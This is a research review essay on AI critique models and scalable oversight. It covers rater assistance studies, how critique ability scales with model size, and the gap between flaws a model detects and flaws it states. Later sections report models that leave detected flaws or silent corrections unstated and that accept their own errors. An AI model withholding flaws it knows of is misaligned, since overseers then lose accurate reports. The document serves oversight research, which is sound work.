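The 2022 study didn't compare critiques with other kinds of help, except critiques with added quotations. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared nine displays from a single assistant, on a task whose correct answers were more reliable. Raters judged whether individual sentences from Gemini's replies to real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already labeled each of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority label counted as correct.

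The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with the most common verdict. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers compares the arrangement to a sandwich, with the assistant better at fact-checking than the raters but worse than experts. The aim is for the raters and the assistant to match the experts by working together.

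The assistant's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. A developer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and give the other sentences to people. To find out what help those people should get, the researchers showed different parts of the assistant's output to separate groups averaging 72 raters each. The table shows how accurate individual raters were on the 280 sentences with each of the main displays.

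| What raters saw | All 280 | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | worse |
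| Verdict only | no clear change | better | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | better | worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

"Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from raters who had no help. The 45% is calculated from the other two numbers in that row and the share of sentences on which the assistant was right; the paper doesn't report it.

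Quotations with reasoning and a verdict had the largest effect in both directions, raising accuracy by about 15 points when the assistant was right and lowering it below chance when the assistant was wrong. These effects nearly canceled out, so the average alone makes the display look harmless and slightly useful. Quotations alone were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, and they did no measurable harm when the assistant's hidden verdict was wrong.

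The harm occurred even though raters had learned in a tutorial that the assistant made mistakes and had seen a notice above its output that it could be misleading. Offering a bonus equal to an hour's pay to raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right didn't reduce the harm from reasoning with a verdict either. All of the displays made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them down most.

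The two opposing outputs were a simple form of debate. Raters who saw them did no better or worse than raters without help, whether or not the assistant's usual verdict was right. The researchers suspect that many raters ignored the outputs. This display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the assistant had not been trained to argue for a given side.

### Practice makes the help less useful

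The benefit of quotations may not last. The researchers later repeated part of the study with the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Their accuracy without help on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This also weakens the paper's best result. When people with quotations judged the uncertain sentences and the assistant judged the rest, together they were right on 91.3% of all sentences, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help. But the people with quotations worked in a later round that was open to previous participants. When both groups worked in the same later round, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%. Most of the two-point gain could therefore come from practice, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have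 contributed.

The raters in the 2022 experiment were contractors from the same pool that had written the critic's training data, so many of them presumably had a lot of practice criticizing summaries. That makes their improvement more impressive. Still, the DeepMind result suggests that a developer can't rely on a single measurement of an assistant's value.

### Reasons without a verdict

Critics leave the verdict to the rater, which should make a bad critique easier to ignore. The DeepMind results only partly support this idea. When the assistant was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict greatly reduced raters' accuracy, while seeing only the reasoning did no significant harm. But raters who saw only the reasoning were not significantly more accurate overall than raters who had no help.

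One possible explanation is that the reasoning reveals the verdict. In the paper's example of the assistant's output, the explanation is that multiple sources confirm that strawberries contain vitamin C, so a reader hardly needs to see the verdict "accurate". Critiques also reveal a verdict, since a rater who reads "The last sentence is irrelevant" is told that the answer has a flaw. A rater who reads quotations, however, still has to decide what they imply.

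A critic might therefore do better to direct the rater to the last lines of the story about the king and let them discover the Minecraft connection themselves. The 2022 experiments didn't test this, because raters never saw quotations without a critique. Those raters already had the whole passage, whereas a fact-checker has to find a source first, so selected quotations probably save more work in fact-checking. A quotation may not be enough to reveal an omission, because the rater also has to notice that the answer lacks what the quotation mentions.

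The side the assistant argues for also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check details that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation from a model prompted to justify the answer. People with the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them were less likely to detect errors.

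A critic argues against the answer, so if the critic is wrong, the rater is more likely to mark down a good answer than to approve a bad one. This fits the 2022 data, where help led to more invalid critiques as well as more valid ones. A critic could be a reasonable choice when missed errors do much more harm than false alarms, but its mistakes still matter even though it gives no verdict.

### Other studies from 2026

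Jain also worked on two later studies, which tried other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, only on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People mainly adopted correct suggestions and caught few additional errors.

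The other study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some raters saw up to three candidate answers with short rationales, in random order and without the model's confidence, to make it harder to just follow the model. Others answered questions that a model had split into subtasks. On the one dataset where the researchers report this, the model had already filled in most of the subtasks. The table shows how often a vote among three raters gave the right answer.

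| Kind of help | All questions, without help | All questions, with help | Model wrong, without help | Model wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The overall figures hardly changed, but raters with help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. On detailed unsafe plans, which people judged well without help, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks. Raters sometimes didn't choose the right answer even when it was on the list. On the questions about lying, when the model's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of raters who picked a candidate picked the right one.

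The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference. The two studies also disagree about how much harm candidate answers do when the model is wrong, possibly because Xu and colleagues used only questions the model was unsure about. A model that is confidently wrong probably gives a more persuasive rationale for its mistake, and its other candidate answers are more likely to look like filler.

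*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides a counterexample, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People were right 48.5% of the time when they saw only the model's prediction and 72.5% when they also saw its explanation. The model alone was right 60% of the time. Of the four kinds of help tested, explanations also led people to recover from the largest share of the model's errors, though only 47.5%. LSAT questions contain everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, which may be why bad explanations did less harm here than in fact-checking. If so, critiques should be safest when they refer to something the rater can see, as most critiques of summaries do.

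Debate also did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) than in DeepMind's study. People answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also concludes that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that result was 1.0, so the result is not evidence that the benefit carried over.

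Apart from debate, where each side can attack the other's case, none of these studies gave people a list of flaws in an answer. They show how people react to a model's answers and explanations, and critiques may work differently. People can adopt a candidate answer without checking it, but a critique at least draws their attention to a possible mistake.

However, raters who notice a mistake don't always change their ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of these errors and raised false alarms about 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases when the AI's assessment contained an error, and in 17% when it was correct. The 2022 raters did give lower ratings when they had critiques, perhaps because listing the flaws was part of their task.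 In ordinary RLHF, a flaw that a rater notices but doesn't factor into the rating has no effect on training.

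## How critique ability changes with model size and computation

Most of the experiments with raters used a single critic, so they don't show whether critics will stay useful as models improve. A more capable model writes better critiques, but it also writes answers with fewer and subtler flaws. If answers improve faster than critiques, raters will get less help as flaws become harder for them to find.

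Saunders and colleagues expected models to be able to criticize their own answers to some extent, because recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it. This isn't obvious, since a model that understood a flaw could perhaps have avoided it, as they point out.

### The grid of critics and answerers

In 2022 the researchers compared five pre-trained models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Ranking the models by number of parameters would have been misleading because their pre-training data also differed. A model gives a probability p to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −log p. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%. The researchers measured loss on the data for summaries and critiques, which all five models had in common. Among models that were directly comparable, loss closely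 tracked the number of parameters.

Models of different sizes criticized each other's answers as well as their own, and raters judged whether the critiques were helpful. Larger models wrote helpful critiques of a given model's answers more often, but their answers were also harder for a given model to criticize. When each model criticized its own answers, the share of helpful critiques rose with size, so critique ability improved faster than the answers became harder to fault.

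Larger models' answers are harder to critique partly because they more often have no flaw to find. Raters found nothing to criticize in less than 15% of answers from the worst models and over 30% of answers from the best. To allow for this, the grid includes only answers in which a rater had found a flaw. Self-critique also improved with model size when the researchers counted all answers.

This filter probably excludes some of the most interesting cases. It removes an answer from the grid if the rater misses its only flaw, and raters working alone missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws in the assistance experiment. The results therefore mostly concern flaws that people could find without help. A nitpick also counts as helpful, so a larger critic could score better without finding the flaws that matter most.

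Saunders and colleagues note that their training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which could have favored the larger critics, though they think this effect was minimal. More importantly, they had no strong reason to believe the trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would hold if both answering and critiquing were trained with reinforcement learning.

Results on the four artificial tasks were less consistent. Larger models generally wrote better explanations of why an answer was wrong, but not on every task. Model sizes are also harder to compare here because each model had trained on its own mistakes.

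Size also affected whether models could use critiques. Larger models improved their summaries by revising them, while small ones gained little or nothing. But revising with a critique beat revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. Writing eight new answers and keeping the best worked about as well and took roughly the same computation. Critiques may therefore not be worth using to improve answers automatically, though a rater can't get the same help from eight unexplained answers.

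### Near chance in 2023

A year later, Luo, Lin and colleagues reported much weaker results in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023). They collected answers from Google's PaLM-2 models to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Other models analyzed each answer, then judged whether it was correct. Random guesses would have been right about half the time.

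Models of medium size or smaller did about as well as guessing. The largest PaLM-2 model did clearly better on mathematics and TruthfulQA, but was right only 54% of the time on code. When models judged their own answers, larger ones did better in mathematics but not on TruthfulQA, where every size was near chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors are often slips, which a second look can catch. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to repeat it when judging its own answer.

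These figures understate how well the models would have done on ordinary answers. The researchers chose questions on which the answering models were uncertain, and they found that critics were less accurate on such questions. They also chose wrong answers that were likely to fool a critic. They scored only the final verdict, not the analysis before it. Most of the models had no training beyond pre-training, whereas the 2022 models had learned from thousands of human critiques.

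### What critique training is worth

In the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues measured the effect of training a model to write critiques. They trained a family of GPT-4-style models using different amounts of pre-training computation. At each size, they compared a model trained to write critiques with a ChatGPT model that they only prompted for critiques. Contractors judged whether the critiques caught bugs that other contractors had planted in code.

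Larger models missed fewer bugs, and critique training helped at every size. By extending the trend for the prompted models, the researchers estimated that a prompted model would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to match the trained critic.

They call this extrapolation naive, and it applies to planted bugs like the ones the critic had trained on. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced and raters had already caught, the trained critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT, partly because it had become more cautious. The estimate also leaves out the several months spent collecting human judgments. Even if the true factor is much smaller than 30, size alone predicts a critic's ability poorly.

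### Whether critique ability is "emergent"

Luo and colleagues conclude that critique is an emergent ability, meaning one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This describes their plots fairly well, but the pattern may be mostly a result of the test. It is hard to tell a sudden jump from a steady climb with only a few sizes in each model family and only one model clearly above chance. A yes-or-no test also has a floor at 50%, which hides improvements too small to change the verdict.

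CriticGPT's developers trained discriminators to tell whether a contractor had tampered with a program. Small models struggled with the task, but performance improved smoothly with size.

The clearest evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models judged each other's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As models' ability to solve problems increased, their ability to judge solutions improved roughly linearly on problems of medium difficulty, leveled off on easy ones, and improved only past a threshold on hard ones. The same models' judging ability would therefore look emergent on one set of problems and not on another. It is reasonable to call the 2023 results emergent, but that doesn't identify a size at which models become able to criticize.

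### Reasoning and longer thinking

By 2025 many models could work through a problem at length before answering, and this mattered more for critics than a moderate increase in size. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 29 models check solutions that three leading models of the time had written for recent olympiad problems. Experts had marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, which took over 500 hours in total. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. A critic that accepts 95% of the correct steps but rejects only 10% of the wrong ones scores 18.

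| Model | Trained to reason at length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | no | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | no | 26.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 51.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | yes | 70.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | yes | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 85.8 |

An eight-billion-parameter reasoning model scored about twice as high as an older model nine times its size. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family made no difference. The reasoning models were also newer, so better training in general may explain part of the gap. But *DeepCritic* (2025) also found that reasoning training on other tasks carried over to critique. The weak models failed mainly by approving nearly everything.

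Pandit and colleagues also varied how long the same model could think, so differences between model generations don't affect the comparison. With more thinking, gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 to 70.9 and gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6. The smaller model with more thinking beat the larger one with less. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 brief attempts by the smaller model brought no real improvement. They suggest that checking a proof takes sequential reasoning, which many brief attempts can't replace. A tendency to approve proofs would also explain this result, because if most attempts miss an error, the majority vote misses it too.

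Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI ran a similar experiment on code. They started with problems that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. They then had GPT-5.1-Codex review the same code with different amounts of computation and measured its recall, the share of these known problems that it found. The model found many of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

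Recall was consistently higher on human-written code than on code by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. It also fell faster on Codex's code as the researchers reduced the budget. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks, so this fits the idea that a model has more trouble finding its own mistakes. But the mistakes in the two kinds of code may differ in other ways, and Trębacz and colleagues suggest only that one kind may be harder to check.

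The test contained only problems that people had already confirmed, so the reviewer got no credit for finding new ones. Longer thinking might have helped it find some new ones, so the experiment may understate the benefit of thinking longer.

### Whether the critic must be as strong as the answerer

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a modern version of the 2022 grid, although their models gave verdicts instead of writing critiques for a rater. Stronger models' mistakes were again harder to detect, so filtering out wrong answers can help weak answerers more. When GPT-4o removed answers it judged wrong, the gap between a nine-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family shrank by 76%. In some cases, such as with strong answerers, GPT-4o had no advantage over a seven-billion-parameter critic, but only because neither helped much.

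Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about weaker critics because models were more accurate at checking the steps in their own solutions than at solving them. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a critic that approves every step is as accurate at checking as it was at solving, and it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones to do better. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three answering models, couldn't identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions.

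A critic as strong as the answerer may still miss errors if it shares the answerer's blind spots. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, all six models had 2.3 to 8.5 times higher odds of accepting an error when it was their own. If a model would otherwise accept an error half the time, it would accept the error about 70% to 90% of the time when it was its own.

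*AudioProcessBench* (2026) found that most of the stronger reasoning critics were also worse at critiquing their own reasoning about audio than that of other models. But a test described in *ACT as Human* (2025) didn't show this effect. GPT-4o found 160 errors in its own labels for medical images, and five other models found between 149 and 170.

### Weak critics for strong models

A weaker critic could still help if the stronger model can work out the details itself. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with two pairs of models in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. The strong model answered a question, the weak one criticized the answer, and the strong one revised it. One pair was Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on IFEval, which measures whether answers follow instructions. The other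 was Qwen3-8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, tested on 60 competition mathematics problems from AIME. The table gives the percentage of questions with a correct final answer in one attempt, and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, strong model alone | 50.5 | 61.6 | 71.7 |
| One attempt, with weak critic | 52.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| 16 attempts, strong model alone | 83.8 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
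| 16 attempts, with weak critic | 90.4 | 90.8 | 90.0 |
| 16 attempts, with a bad critique | 83.3 | 88.0 | – |

Each gain on AIME amounts to two problems. The results for 16 attempts also assume somebody can recognize the one correct answer among them, which is the task critics are supposed to help with.

A bigger weakness is that the strong model never revised its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second try. For the last row, the researchers reused a single critique for all 16 attempts and, where they could, picked one that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This removed the whole benefit on the science questions. On IFEval, about ten of the 13 points remained, which makes it doubtful that the critic's advice was the main reason for the improvement there.

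Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as it would after a useful critique, but without seeing one. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so the supervision came from an answer key or an automatic check as well as from the weak critic.

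Two studies give some further evidence that trained critics can help models larger than themselves. Yu and colleagues found that their small critics helped a 70-billion-parameter answerer in particular, compared with letting it revise without a critique. In the RefCritic study, Tang and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter critic to filter larger models' answers to competition problems before a majority vote. For the reasoning model QwQ, this raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over an ordinary vote among 32 answers. Self-critique raised QwQ's accuracy by 0.4 points and sometimes lowered the other models' accuracy.

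### Reviewers from another company

If models overlook their own mistakes, a critic from a different company might find more of them even if it is no stronger. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini models reviewed them in new sessions. There were 900 review sessions across all conditions.

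Two reviews by Claude found 64 of 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest reviewer, did no better than Claude on its own. The experiment therefore supports adding a strong second reviewer, but doesn't establish that it needs to be a different model.

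The measurements are also rough. The matching program could credit a reviewer who named the right line but didn't identify the error. It also compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found.

Newer models still struggle to tell correct code from incorrect code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, review changes to real software projects. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, while the three from OpenAI rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

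This resembles the 2023 result, but both the reviewers and the models whose work they judged are far more capable. An implementation counted as wrong only if its author had submitted it as finished and it then failed hidden tests, so the reviewers never saw errors that the author had noticed and fixed. OpenAI's budget experiment had the opposite bias, because it contained only problems that a review model had already found. Neither test measures the share of all mistakes in new code that a reviewer would catch. The November test also required only a verdict, so it doesn't measure whether a written critique would have directed a programmer to the right line.

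## Flaws that a model can detect but does not state

A model may give a summary a high probability of containing a flaw and then write only a complaint about spelling. Either it has detected a serious flaw that it doesn't state, or its score reflects something other than a flaw. To find out how much models leave unsaid, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model:

- Generating (G): writing an answer.
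- Discriminating (D): telling good answers from bad ones, using the critiqueability score.
- Critiquing (C): stating what is wrong with an answer so that a person can confirm it.

These abilities can't be measured in the same unit because one produces answers, another probabilities and the third sentences. The researchers therefore used each one to obtain an answer to the same question and compared the quality of the answers, a method called best-of-N. For G, they took a single answer. For D, the model wrote N answers and they kept the one with the lowest critiqueability score. For C, the model also wrote a critique of each of the N answers, and a rater judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was. They kept the answer with the mildest flaw, and a critique that the rater rejected counted as the mildest. In the main experiments, N was 2.

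### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and writes two independent answers to each. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so the choice matters only in the remaining 48%, where one is right and the other wrong. If p is the share of correct answers and s is how often the right answer wins in these mixed pairs, the accuracy after choosing is

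p² + 2p(1 − p)s

| How the answer is chosen | Right choice in mixed pairs | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (G) | – | 60% |
| Rater guided by critiques (C) | 70% | 69.6% |
| Discriminator (D) | 80% | 74.4% |
| Perfect choice | 100% | 84% |

The gap between generating and discriminating is 14.4 percentage points, which means the model can often tell when its own answers are poor. The gap between generating and critiquing is 9.6 points, so showing people the critiques would help them pick better answers. The gap between critiquing and discriminating, which Saunders and colleagues call the CD gap, is 4.8 points. It is positive when the discriminator does better, and is meant to capture flaws that the model detects but can't explain to a person. A critic can also lose points by writing convincing critiques of good answers.

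A positive gap between generating and critiquing is easy to achieve, because critiques only have to do better than picking an answer at random. The size of a gap also depends on how often the pairs are mixed. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same 80% and 70% would produce a CD gap of only 1.8 points. For summaries, the researchers also measured how often people preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare.

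### What the 2022 experiments found

Models were better at discriminating and critiquing than at generating, except on tasks they couldn't do at all. The CD gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT (a logical formula task) and negative for addition and reading comprehension. An appendix to the paper also lists alphabetizing as negative, but the main text doesn't.

On summaries, the gap stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models wrote critiques that were rated more helpful, but these didn't catch up with the discriminator. On most of the artificial tasks, the gap may have shrunk in larger models. OpenAI concluded that the models can detect some problems that they "can't or don't articulate".

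The result for summaries is less certain than this conclusion suggests, because raters made the final judgment of quality, and they overlook many flaws. The discriminator learned from such raters, so if they generally miss a type of flaw, its choice matches their ratings. A critique that pointed out the flaw could lead a rater to reject the answer that other raters preferred, which would lower the critic's measured performance. Some of the gap could therefore come from critiques that correctly identify flaws other raters missed. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that systematic oversights by raters would especially damage their measurements.

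### Why the critic sometimes wins

A negative gap means that a model can point out flaws better than it can detect them. This is probably because a person, or a program in the artificial tasks, checks each critique before it counts, while nobody checks the discriminator's score.

No critique of a correct sum can pass the check, so a false critique never leads to the wrong choice. The critic can fail only by finding no valid flaw in the wrong sum, and the choice is then a coin toss. A critic that finds a real error in just 40% of wrong sums would lead to the right choice in 40% of mixed pairs plus half of the remaining 60%, which gives the 70% in the worked example. The critic can even propose errors that it has little confidence in, because the check removes the bad guesses.

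The positive gap on 3-SAT is therefore more informative. The critic had the same advantage there and still did worse than the discriminator, so it must often have failed to name an unsatisfied clause.

Saunders and colleagues expect the advantage from checking to become small in very large models, which should be able to predict which critiques a person will accept. They also consider it a real benefit of involving a person, not just a measurement error. The critic could also do better because writing out a critique may help a model work out whether the answer is wrong, and because writing many critiques uses more computation than giving a single score.

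### Eight critiques instead of one

One critique per answer is a harsh test, because a model might mention the spelling first and the serious error second. The researchers therefore tried versions with eight critiques of each summary:

| Version | Critique used | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| C | the only one written | rater |
| C₈ | the one of eight with the highest helpfulness score | rater |
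| C_h8 | the most severe valid one of all eight | rater |
| C_m | the only one written | the model's helpfulness score |
| C_m8 | the one of eight with the highest helpfulness score | the model's helpfulness score |

Choosing the best of eight critiques worked better than using a single one, and showing the rater all eight worked better still, though even that seemed to do worse than the discriminator. The improvement from extra critiques is some evidence that the model can articulate flaws it leaves out of a single critique.

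The versions without a rater gave noisier results. With one critique, the helpfulness score did about as well as a person, but eight critiques brought no clear improvement. Using critiques to pick the best of four answers worked consistently better than using them to pick the best of two, but picking the best of eight may have been worse than picking the best of four.

### The test of two-step debate

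C_m8 is close to a two-step debate, in which an answer counts as good only if the critique of it isn't helpful. It separated honest from misleading summaries less well than the critiqueability score did, on a test where the right choice doesn't depend on raters finding the flaw.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that a simple two-step debate wouldn't have worked as well as ordinary RLHF for this task, and that debate may be harder to get started than recursive reward modeling. This form of debate depends entirely on a model that scores critiques reliably, whereas in recursive reward modeling a person reads several critiques and can ignore the bad ones.

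Later work on debate is more encouraging about short exchanges. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that judges of code and logic got most of the benefit from the critic's first message, and that removing the rebuttals hardly changed the results in the pairings where this was tested. It recommends checking beforehand that the critic can classify answers better than the judge can. The 2022 test didn't meet this condition, because the same model was both critic and judge.

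### What the gap may consist of

If the discriminator relies on statistical cues such as a contractor's writing style, it has not detected a specific flaw that the critic could state. Some of the gap between the discriminator and the critic may also come from training, because the discriminator had about twice as many training examples of summaries and the critic had only learned to imitate people. Better training could close this part of the gap. The gap matters most for oversight when the model knows about a specific flaw and doesn't report it.

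Researchers have since looked for such knowledge inside models with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's written solution to a mathematics problem was wrong. For a three-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one about 95% of the time. The models expressed hardly any doubt, giving their wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for right ones.

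The gap between what a model detects and what it states may be smaller than it looks here, because two solutions drawn at random usually answer different problems, so the probe can score well by recognizing hard problems. The researchers also used the probe to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem, the best-of-N method from 2022. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Choice among 12 solutions | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
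|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Perfect choice | 88 | 91 |

On this test the probe was barely better than chance for one model and slightly worse for the other. It also predicted failure fairly well from the first step of a solution, before any error had appeared in the text. Such a forecast is useful, but it doesn't identify an error that a critic could point out. Yuan and colleagues did find that wrong solutions tended to get higher error scores than right ones to the same problem, though for the three-billion-parameter model they could compare them on only 18 problems. They interpret the signal as knowledge that the model conceals, which seems too strong.

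Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether probes can locate where a solution goes wrong. They resampled continuations from many points in each solution to find the step after which the model almost never reached the right answer. No single probe located this step better than a rule that predicted a late step from the solution's length alone. Their probe for detecting wrong answers scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only surface features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, scored 0.77 to 0.78.

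This supports the idea that statistical cues explain much of what a discriminator detects, at least in reasoning models with four and eight billion parameters. Other kinds of probes might do better. Also, a critic should sometimes report a different step from the one after which a solution can't be saved, since a model may recover from an earlier mistake.

The evidence that models leave detected flaws unstated is clearer when nobody has asked them for criticism. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 defective questions with images, such as a question about skull anatomy paired with a geometric diagram. On average, the models pointed out the defect only 33% of the time. Reasoning models often identified the defect in their reasoning but left it out of the reply, apparently to comply with the request. They could have stated it, since they had already put it into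 words. A critic is explicitly told to find flaws, which should remove at least some of this reluctance.

### Silent corrections in reasoning models

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how models recover from errors without mentioning them. They inserted an arithmetic mistake near the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted mistake is that 3 + 4 = 6, and the model then concludes that she earns $20. But in its final answer, the model writes that 3 + 4 = 7 and gives the correct amount, $18, without acknowledging any mistake.

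Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, detected an error but did not state it in 55% to 78% of cases on school mathematics problems. They corrected the error openly in less than 6%. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected it openly.

The researchers then compared the models' internal activations during these final answers with those from ordinary correct runs. They call the average difference the "critique vector". The words most closely associated with it include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait". They also added the vector to a model's activations while it looked for errors in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labeled errors. This raised overall accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and subtracting the vector lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Doing the same with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent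 effect.

These interventions are the best evidence in the study because they show that changing a model's internals changes how well it finds errors. The effects were modest, and the vector also caused some more false alarms in Qwen3-4B. The models only had to give the number of the faulty step, so the experiment doesn't show that their explanations became more useful to a person.

The silent corrections are harder to interpret, because a model that writes 3 + 4 = 7 in its final answer may have noticed the earlier mistake or may just have redone the sum. Phan and colleagues tried to rule out the second explanation by hiding the question, and the two larger R1 models still made most of their corrections. But the corrupted reasoning in their example still mentions the three eggs and the four eggs, so a model could redo the sum without seeing the question.

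Silent correction was also rare when the mistakes were the model's own. The paper reports it in less than 2% of all the original school problems, but most of those solutions contained no mistake to correct. Of the solutions with faulty reasoning, about 5% to 11% still ended with the right answer. This makes sense if the inserted errors were ones the models would rarely make themselves. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models silently notice the mistakes that critics most need to report.

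Yuan and colleagues also tried to use their error signal to improve the models' reasoning, with little success. Removing the signal from the activations raised accuracy by at most four points, and a stronger version of this intervention made the smaller model worse. Replacing activations from wrong solutions with ones from correct solutions often made the output worse. The two studies are compatible because their vectors come from different comparisons, and finding an error in a finished solution is a different task from avoiding one.

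### Newer measurements

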